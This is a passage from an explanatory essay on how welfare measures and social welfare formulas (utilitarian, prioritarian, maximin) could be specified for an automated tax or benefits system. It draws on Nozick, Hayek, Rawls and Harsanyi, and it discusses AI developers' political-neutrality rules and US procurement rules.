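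Mökander and Schroeder first object that the system would exclude other political values. People want liberty as well as equality, but a system that pursues an inequality score gives no weight to anything outside the score and its constraints. A designer could add more measures, and Mökander and Schroeder themselves expect any realistic goal to combine several, but some values are hard to measure. Korinek argues that prices in markets tend to outweigh ethical considerations partly because prices are so clear and visible. A published inequality score could have the same advantage over values that have no score.

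They also object that the system would override people's sense of what they owe each other. Many taxpayers see tax as their contribution to a shared society. The system would treat them as sources of revenue, learn how each group reacts, and take as much as the goal requires. Mökander and Schroeder follow Kant in thinking it wrong to treat people merely as means in this way. It is unclear how much automation would add to the problem, since finance ministries already estimate how taxpayers will react. Automation might even help. Research that Mökander and Schroeder cite on Sweden and the United States found that people trust institutions and obey laws more readily when the rules are clear and consistently applied. An automated tax system might achieve this, but probably not if its policy kept changing.

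The remaining objection, about self-determination, is the most serious. Science is supposed to supply the means while citizens choose the ends. But this system would learn how to shape taxpayers' attitudes and preferences, so it would have helped form the views of the citizens who later vote on its goal. Their approval would be poor evidence that the goal was right.

The strength of this objection depends heavily on the system's design. A system has far less opportunity to change what people want if it has no data on attitudes, runs only in simulation and produces a tax schedule for a legislature to vote on. Taxes would still influence behaviour, but nobody would be adjusting them to change voters' minds. The objection therefore counts strongly against letting an optimiser experiment on the public, but only weakly against giving it a written goal.

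Mökander and Schroeder doubt that the usual remedies of fairness, transparency and accountability would be enough, because those remedies also assume that social life can be measured and controlled. Their answer to Sparks and Jayaram is that uneven enforcement has always softened the effect of laws, and that people might dislike their own rules if a machine enforced them perfectly. In South Africa, a clerk who saw that a bank deposit was a loan could have ignored the deposit.

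Even so, they concede a major point to the other side. An AI system can't optimise a policy until someone states the goal precisely, and the public can then examine and debate that goal. Most people could follow a debate about whether the tax system in the thought experiment should aim for equal incomes or equal opportunities, even though few could follow how the system works. They think this benefits democracy, provided that the goal comes from a democratic process.

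### The case against any target distribution

All of this assumes that a society may choose a distribution and aim for it, which the philosopher Robert Nozick denied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people are entitled to what they acquired fairly or received through voluntary exchange or gift from someone who was entitled to it. In his view, if everyone is entitled to what they hold, the overall distribution is just, however unequal it is.

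Nozick's best-known argument begins with whatever distribution the reader thinks is fair. A million basketball fans then each choose to pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000. The original distribution is gone, although everyone acted freely with money that was rightfully theirs. To restore it, the state has to forbid the payments or take some of the proceeds. In the town, if the system reaches its target on Monday and the Bensons pay Ana $50 for babysitting on Tuesday, it has to start correcting again. An AI that monitors incomes continuously would make the corrections faster, which Nozick would consider worse.

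The economist Friedrich Hayek reached a similar conclusion for different reasons in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976). He argued that only conduct can be just or unjust, and that nobody in a market decides what each person will get, so a low income may be a misfortune but isn't an injustice. Hayek also thought that no planner could gather the scattered knowledge that prices reflect. Better data and models might eventually weaken this practical argument, but not the moral one. He did accept a guaranteed minimum income, so his view allows a system that tops up incomes to a fixed minimum.

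Egalitarians usually reply that there is no natural distribution for the state to disturb. What people own depends on laws about contracts, inheritance, patents and companies, and different laws would have produced different fortunes. Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002) that income before tax has no special moral standing, because the market that produced it depends on a government funded by taxes. John Rawls held that justice applies mainly to the basic rules of a society. If everyone knows the tax rules in advance, Chamberlain can sign his contract knowing what he will keep, and nobody has to interfere with particular payments. This reply works much better for a stable tax schedule than for the constantly changing one that Mökander and Schroeder imagine.

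Property with no injustice in its history is also rare, since much of the world's land changed hands by force at some point. Nozick accepted that past injustice needs a remedy. He suggested that where the details are lost, a rough remedy might be to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, which is close to maximin.

These replies show that existing holdings also need a justification, but not that any particular target is right. A follower of Nozick can still say that governments enforce property rights without having invented them, just as they enforce laws against assault without having made assault wrong. The disagreement is largely about whether property rights exist independently of the state, which a designer can't settle.

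Nozick's objection to a target doesn't rule out written instructions. "Tax only enough to pay for police, courts and defence" is an explicit instruction too, and someone would still have to decide whether each person pays the same amount or the same share of income. A public authority that agrees with Nozick has as much reason as any other to write its rule down, because a language model without a written rule may redistribute by default.

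### What developers and the US government require

AI developers have written rules for their models about contested political questions, but those rules mostly concern what a model should say. The character traits that Anthropic has used in training since early 2024 include a commitment to discuss politics objectively and "to avoid taking strong partisan stances". By November 2025 the company had also told Claude, in the standing instructions it receives before every conversation, to avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terms, according to Fortune (2025). On Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, which covered models that are now old, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) and ahead of GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%).

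Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, doesn't commit the model to one moral theory. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which the company says it cares less about Claude's ethical theorising than about its "ethical practice", and hopes Claude can act well without first resolving the philosophical questions. This is a reasonable way to train a general assistant, but it gives a town no number for weighing Carl's $100 against Ana's. Anthropic publishes the constitution partly so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviours it intended. Publishing welfare weights would likewise let people tell which of a benefits system's behaviours were intended.

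OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules from the February 2025 version, including assuming an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and not helping anyone with the targeted manipulation of political views. The first two are defaults that a user can change. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* criticised OpenAI for implying that a model can give "important context" without getting into controversy.

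Neutrality rules work well enough when someone asks whether taxes on the rich should go up, because the model can set out both sides. They are much less useful when someone asks for a finished budget, because the model can't give the same $100 to both Ana and Carl, and presenting several perspectives doesn't decide who gets it. A model can also follow every neutrality rule and still have the distributive leanings that researchers have measured.

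In the US, President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget director, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies to comply. The memo expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance that treats every agency that buys language models as responsible for enforcing the truthfulness and neutrality principles.

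The order was still in force in late October 2026, but agencies were applying it differently. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, had tightened the neutrality duty in its June draft, according to the law firm Jenner & Block, but softened it in the clause that took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the ban on ideological judgments has mostly disappeared. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually, while the government may still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. The Pentagon was stricter. In a memo of 20 October, it called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied contract templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

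Vought's memo covers language models and doesn't mention redistribution or welfare weights. A planner like the AI Economist would come under it only if an agency chose to apply it more widely. For language models, the exception for judgments that the user can see probably matters most. A vendor would seem to break the rule if it secretly trained a model to give Carl twice Ana's weight, but an agency probably wouldn't if it put the same weight in its own instructions, where its staff could read it. The "end user" is presumably the official using the model, though, so Carl would need some other right to find out his weight.

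## Choosing what counts as a person's welfare

Before a town can weigh Carl's $100 against Ana's, it has to decide how to measure what the money does for them. The usual candidates are income or consumption, satisfied preferences, reported life satisfaction, and capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be. These measures often identify the same people as badly off, but their results are more likely to differ for someone like Carl, who has a decent income and an expensive disability, or for people who have got used to having little.

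| Measure | Main data | What it tends to miss | How a system could raise the score without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income or consumption | Tax and benefit records, spending surveys | Illness, care costs, unpaid care | Replace a free service with a smaller cash payment |
| Satisfied preferences | Purchases, house prices, surveys of what people would pay | Mistaken predictions, wants that people have given up on | Steer people towards wanting what is cheap |
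| Life satisfaction | National surveys | Hardship that people have adapted to, anyone outside the survey | Coax people into giving higher numbers |
| Capabilities | Statistics on health, schooling, housing and transport | How people feel about their lives | Give Carl a bus pass where no bus has a ramp |

### Why money is not welfare

Income is the easiest measure to use because tax authorities already have a figure for most people. Consumption is often a better guide to the living standards of people who live on savings or have irregular pay, but governments usually have consumption data for only a sample of households.

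A dollar does more for some people than for others. Economists often assume that welfare is the logarithm of income, so every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. Under this assumption, an extra $1,000 adds ln(11,000 ÷ 10,000) = 0.0953 for someone with an income of $10,000 and ln(101,000 ÷ 100,000) = 0.00995 for someone with an income of $100,000. The same $1,000 therefore adds about 9.6 times as much welfare for the poorer person.

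For small gains, this formula gives each person a weight of 1 ÷ income. If the town counts Carl's income after care costs, he has $400 and Ana has $800, so his weight is twice hers. If it ignores care costs, he has $1,400 and his weight is 0.57 times hers.

The logarithm also gives extreme weight to people with incomes near zero. Someone with a recorded income of $1 a month would have 800 times Ana's weight. Some people with records like that are destitute, but others are students with generous parents or business owners who had a bad year. The system would favor the people with the lowest recorded incomes, and applicants would learn to make theirs look lower. Treating every income below, say, $300 as $300 would reduce both problems.

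Even an accurate income figure omits much of what affects a person's welfare. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, point out that neither income nor willingness to pay can reflect what it is like to be "sick or sacked". Income figures also exclude unpaid care. Suppose two neighbours who each look after their own mother agree to look after each other's instead, each paying the other $1,000 a month. Each neighbour's recorded income rises by $1,000 a month. A system designed to raise recorded income would count this as progress, although neither neighbour has any more to spend and the mothers are probably no better off.

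### Preferences, life satisfaction and capabilities

Measuring welfare by satisfied preferences means judging how far people get what they want. Economists infer how much people want something from their behaviour, such as paying extra for a house near a park, or ask them what they would pay. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British finance ministry's guidance on judging public spending, allows surveys only where robust evidence from behaviour is lacking, because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. Both methods give more weight to the preferences of the rich unless someone corrects for income, since people with more money can offer more for the same thing.

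People can also be poor judges of what will affect them. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) describes a study of sewage flooding for the water company Anglian Water. Flooding inside a home was estimated to do £101,500 of harm based on what customers said they would pay to avoid it, and £145,220 based on the life satisfaction of people whose homes had flooded. For flooding outside the home, the figures were £7,200 and £16,375. The customers may have underestimated how bad flooding is, but the surveys also asked them about a hypothetical risk, and other differences between flooded and unflooded households may have affected the life satisfaction figures.

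A deeper problem is that wants depend on what people are used to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes one person who is content with cheap food and another who is satisfied only by caviar. A planner that tried to satisfy everyone equally would spend more on the caviar eater, and very little on someone who had stopped hoping for anything.

*Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq 2021) discusses measures that combine a person's circumstances with their preferences. One such measure is equivalent income, which for Carl is the income that, with good health, he would consider just as good as his present life. If he says $350, his score is $350, however cheerful or gloomy he is. This is fairer to people who have adapted to hardship, but the town would need to know how each resident values health against money, and residents would have a reason to exaggerate.

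Life satisfaction is much easier to collect. The usual question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10. Almost 90% of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now ask it. The answers also reflect things that income misses. In Britain, GDP per head has recovered since the pandemic but average life satisfaction has not, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026). The World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report 2026* (2026) gives an average of 7.51 in 2025, down from 7.66 before the pandemic. That fall of 0.15 is substantial for a whole country, given that losing a job or a spouse is associated with an average drop of 0.7.

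Adaptation is a problem here too. HM Treasury's 2021 guidance reports that people get used to many changes in their lives, but that unemployment keeps satisfaction low for as long as it lasts and people don't seem to get used to noise. If Carl has got used to his disability and answers 8, a planner will conclude that he needs little help. Some philosophers would accept that conclusion because they think Carl is the best judge of his own life. Others would say it matters that he still can't leave the house without a helper, whether or not he complains.

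The second view leads to capabilities, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed partly because a disabled person may need more money than others to do the same things. The closest existing data set is the UN's Multidimensional Poverty Index, which counts deprivations in health, schooling and living standards. But someone has to decide how much weight to give a year of schooling relative to a safe home. Statistics also tend to record what people do rather than what they could do, so they may show the same food intake for someone who is fasting and someone who can't afford food.

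### Comparing one person with another

Any objective that trades Ana's gains against Carl's has to compare their welfare. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a planner knows only how each person ranks the options, no rule can meet a short list of mild conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. Sen later showed that knowing how strong each person's preferences are doesn't help if nobody can compare that strength between people. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) explains how different kinds of comparison avoid this problem.

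Sen asked which changes to the welfare numbers would preserve their meaning. A formula is usable only if none of those changes alters its ranking of plans. Suppose Plan 1 gives Ana a welfare of 6 and Carl 3, while Plan 2 gives Ana 8 and Carl 2. The table shows which plan ranks higher under a sum, under maximin (which ranks plans by the welfare of the worst-off person), and under a power function (which raises each person's welfare to a power, here one half, or a square root, before adding).

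| Change to the numbers | Sum | Maximin | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plan 2 (10 to 9) | Plan 1 (3 to 2) | Plan 2 (4.24 to 4.18) |
| Multiply Carl's by 4 | Plan 1 (18 to 16) | Plan 2 (8 to 6) | Plan 1 (5.91 to 5.66) |
| Add 5 to Carl's | Plan 2 (15 to 14) | Plan 2 (7 to 6) | Plan 2 (5.47 to 5.28) |
| Turn every 2 into a 0 | Plan 1 (9 to 8) | Plan 1 (3 to 0) | Plan 1 (4.18 to 2.83) |
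| Subtract 2 from everyone's | Plan 2 (6 to 5) | Plan 1 (1 to 0) | Plan 1 (3.00 to 2.45) |

1. If nobody can say how a point for Carl compares with a point for Ana, multiplying his numbers by 4 is only a change of label. But it reverses all three formulas, so none of them is usable.
2. A sum needs comparable units, so that a point is the same amount of welfare for both people. It doesn't matter where each person's scale starts. Adding 5 to Carl's numbers raises both plans equally and leaves the sum's choice unchanged.
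3. Maximin needs comparable levels, because it has to identify who is worse off. Adding 5 to Carl's numbers therefore upsets it. It doesn't need equal steps, though, and turning every 2 into a 0 changes the sum's choice but not maximin's.
4. A power function needs a meaningful zero as well. Subtracting 2 from everyone's numbers reverses the choice made by the square roots, while the sum and maximin stay as they were.

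Income has a natural zero, but 0 on the life satisfaction scale is just the lowest possible answer. It is unclear whether a life at that point has no value, some value, or negative value. A town that wants to apply a power function to life satisfaction therefore has to choose a zero and justify the choice.

Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, observed that moral principles work partly by excluding some information. Maximin, for instance, takes no account of gains to anyone except the worst off. Roberts (2006) found that even when levels and differences of welfare are both comparable, workable rules have to ignore a range of distributional questions. He is also sceptical of attempts to combine welfare with other information.

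But the town doesn't need perfect comparability for every decision. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) examines cases between full comparability and none. If the town moves from Plan 1 to Plan 2, Ana gains 2 points and Carl loses 1. If the town is confident that a point for Carl is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 of Ana's, Plan 2 has the higher sum whatever the exact figure. If the range extends to 3, either plan could have the higher sum, so the system should pass the choice to the councillors.

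### How far to trust life satisfaction scores

Layard and Oparina offer three pieces of evidence that life satisfaction is measured well enough to add up. When people answer the question twice, their two answers differ by similar amounts at every point on the scale, which suggests that the points are evenly spaced. People give similar answers when they mark a continuous line instead of picking a number. And life satisfaction correlates substantially with objective facts and behaviour, which wouldn't happen if everyone used the scale completely differently. Only the last piece of evidence is about comparing people, and Layard and Oparina concede that comparability is "surely not perfect".

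The spacing of the points on a wellbeing scale matters more for some results than for others. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) ran experiments on how people use such scales and found that most departures from even spacing are small. They then reproduced 73 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals and checked how easily uneven spacing could reverse the findings. About 25% of the results change sign under some plausible spacing, and about 60% do if the numbers are assumed to show only the order of the answers. Results from natural experiments and precise estimates are harder to reverse.

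The direction of an effect is much more certain than its size relative to other effects. It is fairly safe to say that unemployment lowers life satisfaction and income raises it, but the amount of income that would make up for losing a job varies a lot with the assumed spacing between points on the satisfaction scale. A government needs to know that amount to choose between cash payments and a jobs programme.

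A separate problem is that people use rating scales differently. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) gave about 3,350 online workers questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is. Some people consistently gave higher numbers than others, or used more of the scale, and these habits varied with demographics. Correcting for them barely changed which characteristics were associated with life satisfaction. But when the researchers also corrected for random errors in the answers, the measured variance in wellbeing fell by more than half.

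The sample wasn't representative, but if much of the apparent inequality in wellbeing comes from how people answer, a planner that pays whoever reports the lowest score will often pay people who simply tend to give low numbers. It would also give everyone a reason to answer 0. Life satisfaction is therefore better suited to estimating the average harm of something, such as unemployment or chronic pain, than to setting an individual's payment. The town would probably do better to base payments on income after care costs, plus allowances for the harms identified from the surveys.

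### What the UK Treasury does

The British government already uses life satisfaction in roughly this way. Its unit is the WELLBY, a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year. Its 2021 guidance sets the value of a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices (range £10,000 to £16,000). If a programme raises participants' satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per person each year.

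In the guidance's example, a young unemployed person finds a minimum-wage job. After lost benefits, the job adds £10,456 a year in income. Being in work also adds 0.46 points of life satisfaction, worth £5,980, beyond the effect of the money. A system that counted only income would miss more than a third of the gain, before any extra weight for low incomes. However, Kaiser and Lepinteur found this kind of trade-off to be fragile.

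A WELLBY has the same monetary value whoever gains it, whereas willingness to pay gives more weight to rich people's gains because they can pay more. A rise in life satisfaction from 2 to 3 counts the same as a rise from 8 to 9. The guidance acknowledges that this assumes the points on the scale are evenly spaced and that a point is worth the same to everyone.

Under the February 2026 edition of the Green Book, wellbeing valuation is one method among several, and officials should reach a balanced judgement that no single score can settle. Layard and Oparina's description of life satisfaction as the Green Book's implicit objective therefore seems too strong. In the ordinary cost-benefit sum, a cash transfer counts as a cost to one person and an equal benefit to another, so redistribution scores zero. Officials have to show who gains and who loses in a separate distributional analysis, where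 they may give more weight to lower incomes. A designer who gave an AI system only the main calculation would give it no reason to redistribute.

The 2021 guidance is still current. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update it. She cited the new Green Book but gave no date for new wellbeing guidance, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

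### Households, lifetimes, risk and borders

A specification also has to define whose welfare it measures and over what period. People in a household share rent and heating, so income per person makes large families look poorer than they are. Governments correct for this by equivalising, which means dividing household income by a number that grows more slowly than the household. A common European scale counts the first adult as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each young child as 0.3. On this scale, the Bensons count as 2.1 people and have $952 each instead of $500.

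If the town raises the lowest equivalised income after care costs, Carl gets $673, Ana $273 and the Bensons $254. If it uses plain income per person instead, the Bensons get $880 and Ana gets nothing. Neither method shows whether both Benson parents can spend the money, which is a reason to measure individuals where the data allow it.

The period over which welfare is measured can matter just as much. If Ana is in her last year of medical school, she is poor this year but will probably be the richest of the three over a lifetime. A system that considers only lifetime income would give her nothing, although she can't pay this month's rent with a future salary. One that considers only the current year would treat her like someone who will always be poor. A loan would suit her better than a grant, but the system will choose a loan only if its objective covers both periods.

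When a policy's effects are delayed, the objective has to specify how much to discount them. The Green Book discounts most future benefits by 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, but effects on health and life by 1.5%. At these rates, a £1,000 benefit that arrives in 30 years counts as £356 today, or £640 if it is a health benefit. The lower rate leaves out the allowance for people becoming richer and getting less from each extra pound. An objective that already uses the logarithm of income should leave out that allowance too, or it will count the diminishing value of money twice.

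Designers must also decide how the system should treat risk. If the town held a lottery for the whole $1,200, each household's expected payment would be $400, the same as under an equal split, but two of the three would get nothing. For Ana, whose income is $800, a one-in-three chance of $1,200 is worth about as much as a certain $286 if welfare is the logarithm of income. The system should therefore average welfare across the possible outcomes, because averaging the money hides the risk. People may still disagree about whether the lottery is fair. Some think it is because everyone had the same chance, while others care about who ends up with nothing.

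The choice of which countries' residents to count may have the largest effects. The Green Book counts benefits to UK residents. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a $1,000 payment does about 35 times as much for someone living on $1,000 a year as for someone on $50,000, so a planner that counted everyone in the world equally would send most of its budget abroad. Few governments would accept that, but an objective that refers only to "people" would not limit payments to a country's own residents.

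Future people are harder to include, partly because policies affect how many of them there will be. Total welfare can rise because there are more people, even if their lives are barely worth living, and average welfare can rise because unhappy people are no longer counted. The British survey behind the official life satisfaction figures leaves out adults in care homes and prisons, so a system that tried to raise the survey average could do so by moving unhappy people into either. For short-term policies, the town can prevent this by fixing the list of residents before the system chooses a policy and continuing to count anyone who later leaves.

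## Choosing a formula that combines many people's welfare

Once the town has a welfare number for each resident, it needs a formula to combine those numbers into one score. Suppose it must choose between two policies that affect Carl, Ana, and Dev, a well-off dentist. Policy A leaves them with welfare of 1, 4 and 9, and policy B leaves all three at 4. Ana is at 4 either way, so the town must decide whether Carl's gain of 3 under policy B outweighs Dev's loss of 5.

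### The main formulas

In these formulas, U is one person's welfare and Σ means "add up over everyone". The utilitarian formula is S = ΣU, which gives A the higher score, 14 to 12.

Prioritarians rank policies by a sum in which gains to worse-off people count for more. They get this effect by bending each person's welfare before adding it, and economists usually do the bending with a power:

S = Σ U^(1−α) ÷ (1−α)

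Here α is inequality aversion, which sets how fast welfare weights fall as a person becomes better off. At α = 0 the formula is the plain sum. At α = 0.5 it adds square roots, which total 6 for both A (1 + 2 + 3) and B (2 + 2 + 2). Dividing by 1 − α doubles both totals, which stay equal, so the planner is indifferent. When α is above 1, 1 − α is negative, and dividing by it makes higher welfare raise the score. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the logarithm, S = Σ ln U, which continues the same pattern of weights.

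A small gain to someone has a weight of 1 ÷ U^α. Under policy A, a small gain to Carl therefore counts 3 times as much as the same gain to Dev when α = 0.5, 9 times as much when α = 1, and 81 times as much when α = 2.

Maximin ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off person, so it ranks B higher because that person has 4 rather than 1. It ranks 4, 4, 4 and 4, 4, 9 equally because their lowest numbers are the same. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on, so it ranks 4, 4, 9 higher.

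A rank-weighted sum orders people from worst off to best off, multiplies each person's welfare by a fixed weight that gets smaller along the order, such as 3, 2 and 1, and adds the results. A person's weight depends on their place in the order, not on how badly off they are.

| Formula | Score for A | Score for B | Choice | Equal level as good as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | 14 | 12 | A | 4.67 |
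| Square roots (α = 0.5) | 6 | 6 | Tie | 4.00 |
| Logarithms (α = 1) | 3.58 | 4.16 | B | 3.30 |
| Power formula, α = 2 | −1.36 | −0.75 | B | 2.20 |
| Rank weights 3, 2, 1 | 20 | 24 | B | 3.33 |
| Maximin | 1 | 4 | B | 1.00 |

Scores from different formulas are in different units, so the last column is easier to compare. It gives the level of welfare that, if all three people had it, the formula would rate exactly as good as A. With logarithms, the town should accept 3.30 each in place of A, even though the total would fall from 14 to 9.9. As α rises, this level drops towards 1, and the power formula behaves more like leximin.

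Some designers use a rank-weighted sum without realising it, by telling a system to maximise total income times (1 − Gini). With weights of 5, 3 and 1 from poorest to richest, the rank-weighted sum for three people equals nine times their average welfare multiplied by (1 − Gini). The designer's instruction therefore counts the poorest of three people five times as much as the richest.

### Conditions that separate the formulas

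Philosophers and economists often choose between formulas by checking which general conditions each one meets. Under the Pareto condition, a policy must count as an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Plain maximin violates this condition because it scores 4, 4, 4 and 4, 4, 9 the same. Anonymity requires the score to stay the same when people swap welfare levels, so A would score the same if Carl had the 9 and Dev the 1.

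The Pigou-Dalton principle requires a formula to count a transfer of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one as an improvement if no welfare is lost and the gap between them shrinks. Moving 3 points from Dev to Carl turns A into 4, 4, 6 but leaves the total at 14, so the sum violates the principle. The principle doesn't by itself favour B over A, because moving from A to B destroys 2 points.

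Separability is the condition that people unaffected by a choice shouldn't influence it. Rank-weighted sums violate it. If Ana were at 10 under both policies instead of 4, the weights of 3, 2 and 1 would put A ahead by 31 to 30, even though nothing would have changed for Carl or Dev. Dev's 9 would become the middle number, so its weight would rise from 1 to 2.

The last condition, continuity, rules out sudden reversals. Leximin violates it, because it ranks 4, 100, 100 above 4, 4, 4 but reverses that ranking if the first person in 4, 100, 100 falls even slightly below 4.

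| Formula | Pareto | Anonymity | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Power formula, α above 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank-weighted sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximin | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), any formula that meets all five conditions must be prioritarian, meaning that it converts each person's welfare using a curve that flattens as welfare rises, then adds up the results. The conditions don't determine how sharply the curve flattens. They don't require a power function either, but power and logarithmic functions are the only curves whose rankings stay the same when the welfare scale changes, such as when everyone's number is doubled.

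Separability is the condition people are most likely to dispute. An egalitarian may think that how bad it is for Carl to be at 1 depends partly on how everyone else is doing, which would make Ana's position relevant. But giving up separability makes policies harder to evaluate. A planner with a rank-weighted objective can't evaluate a grant to three households without knowing where they rank among all the others. Adler and Norheim, who edited a volume on prioritarian policy analysis, recommend additive formulas partly because they are easier to work with.

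### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known arguments for adding up people's welfare without first transforming it. In one of them, a self-interested person chooses a policy while having an equal chance of turning out to be Carl, Ana or Dev. That person's expected welfare is 4.67 under policy A and 4 under policy B, so they pick A if they want the highest expected welfare.

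His other main argument doesn't need an imaginary observer. It assumes that a gamble is worth the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, both for each person and for the group. It also assumes that two gambles are equally good overall if they are equally good for every person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show how addition follows from this with very little mathematics. Their example uses fruit, but grants work just as well:

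1. Imagine a shared toss, in which heads gives both Ana and Carl a grant and tails gives neither of them one. Compare it with a split toss, in which heads gives a grant to Ana alone and tails gives one to Carl alone.
2. Ana has a one-in-two chance of a grant under either toss, and so does Carl. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so they are equally good overall.
3. A gamble is worth the average of its outcomes, so ½ × V(both) + ½ × V(neither) = ½ × V(Ana only) + ½ × V(Carl only), where V is the value of an outcome for the group.
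4. If the scale starts at the outcome in which neither gets a grant, V(neither) is zero. Doubling both sides gives V(both) = V(Ana only) + V(Carl only).

Many egalitarians reject step 2. They prefer the shared toss because it never leaves one person with a grant and the other without. This view is reasonable, but it can lead a planner to overrule everybody. Suppose all three residents can have either a welfare of 4.5 for certain or a single coin toss that gives all of them 1 or all of them 9. The toss gives each person higher expected welfare, 5 against 4.5. But a planner who adds square roots scores the toss at an average of 2 per person and the certain option at 2.12, so it rejects the toss.

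In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged another of Harsanyi's assumptions, that a gamble should be valued only by its outcomes. If a grant can't be split and Ana and Carl would gain equally from it, the sum of welfare is the same whether the town gives it to Ana or tosses a coin. Most people would call the coin toss fairer, but Harsanyi's method gives both options the same value.

The most discussed reply comes from Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark. Harsanyi's theorem adds up "utilities" that describe how people's good depends on risk, which may differ from welfare. Suppose an even chance of 1 or 9 is exactly as good for Carl as a certain 4. His utility then fits the square root of his welfare, since the square roots of 1 and 9 average to 2, the square root of 4. If Ana and Dev are like him, then by Harsanyi's argument the town should add square roots, and A and B tie. The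 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* give the general result that if people's good follows a curve of this kind, the premises support a prioritarian ranking with the same curve.

Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* by arguing that "welfare" had no precise scale until economists began using gambles to measure it. If so, Harsanyi gave a vague word an exact meaning rather than confusing two quantities. This may well settle the dispute among philosophers, but it is less helpful to a designer who has already chosen a scale, such as 0 to 10 for life satisfaction, and still has to decide whether to add those numbers as they are.

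### Rawls's argument for the worst off

John Rawls began from a similar thought experiment and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He asked which rules people would agree on for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. Unlike Harsanyi, he thought they would have no basis for assigning probabilities, and that averaging would be too risky in any case. Pomona College's course notes, *Political Philosophy Fall 2022* (2022), contrast this choice with low-stakes gambling, where a player's losses even out over many rounds. People choose the basic rules of their society once and live with them for life. Because a bad result could be disastrous, Rawls thought they would choose rules that make the worst position in society as good as possible.

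Harsanyi replied that no sensible person makes decisions this way. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975), he says that economists took maximin seriously as a rule for uncertain choices until the mid-1950s, but largely dropped it because it so often recommends unacceptable decisions. A person who followed it every day would never cross a road. Applied to policy, it ranks welfare levels of 4, 4 and 4 above 3.99, 100 and 100. A planner with this objective would spend the whole budget on the worst-off person if that were the only way to help them slightly.

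Rawls didn't think his case rested on that rule. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he called maximin as a principle of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things". His later defence relies on reciprocity. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) explains that this defence starts from an equal division of income and wealth, because gains from an unjust starting point would reflect unequal bargaining power. People may then have more than an equal share only on terms that also benefit those who have least. This defence avoids Harsanyi's objection about risk, but not the one about 3.99 and 100.

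Another difficulty is that people also care about what they might get above the minimum. Pomona College's *The Argument for Rawls's Principles* points out that Rawls's own list of goods contains things everyone wants, so some people might well accept a slightly lower minimum for a good chance of much more. In *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism*, the philosopher Richard Arneson finds the argument for maximin unconvincing but thinks it shows that summing welfare is only one of many possible formulas.

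Rawls also applied his principle to primary goods rather than to welfare. Primary goods are the things people need whatever else they want, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. People disagree about what makes a life go well, and he thought that a just society should give them fair means and leave them responsible for their own aims. In the town, though, an income measure ignores Carl's care costs. Rawls set serious disability aside when he built the theory, so the designer of a system that pays disability benefits has weak grounds for citing him.

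### Parfit's objection to equality

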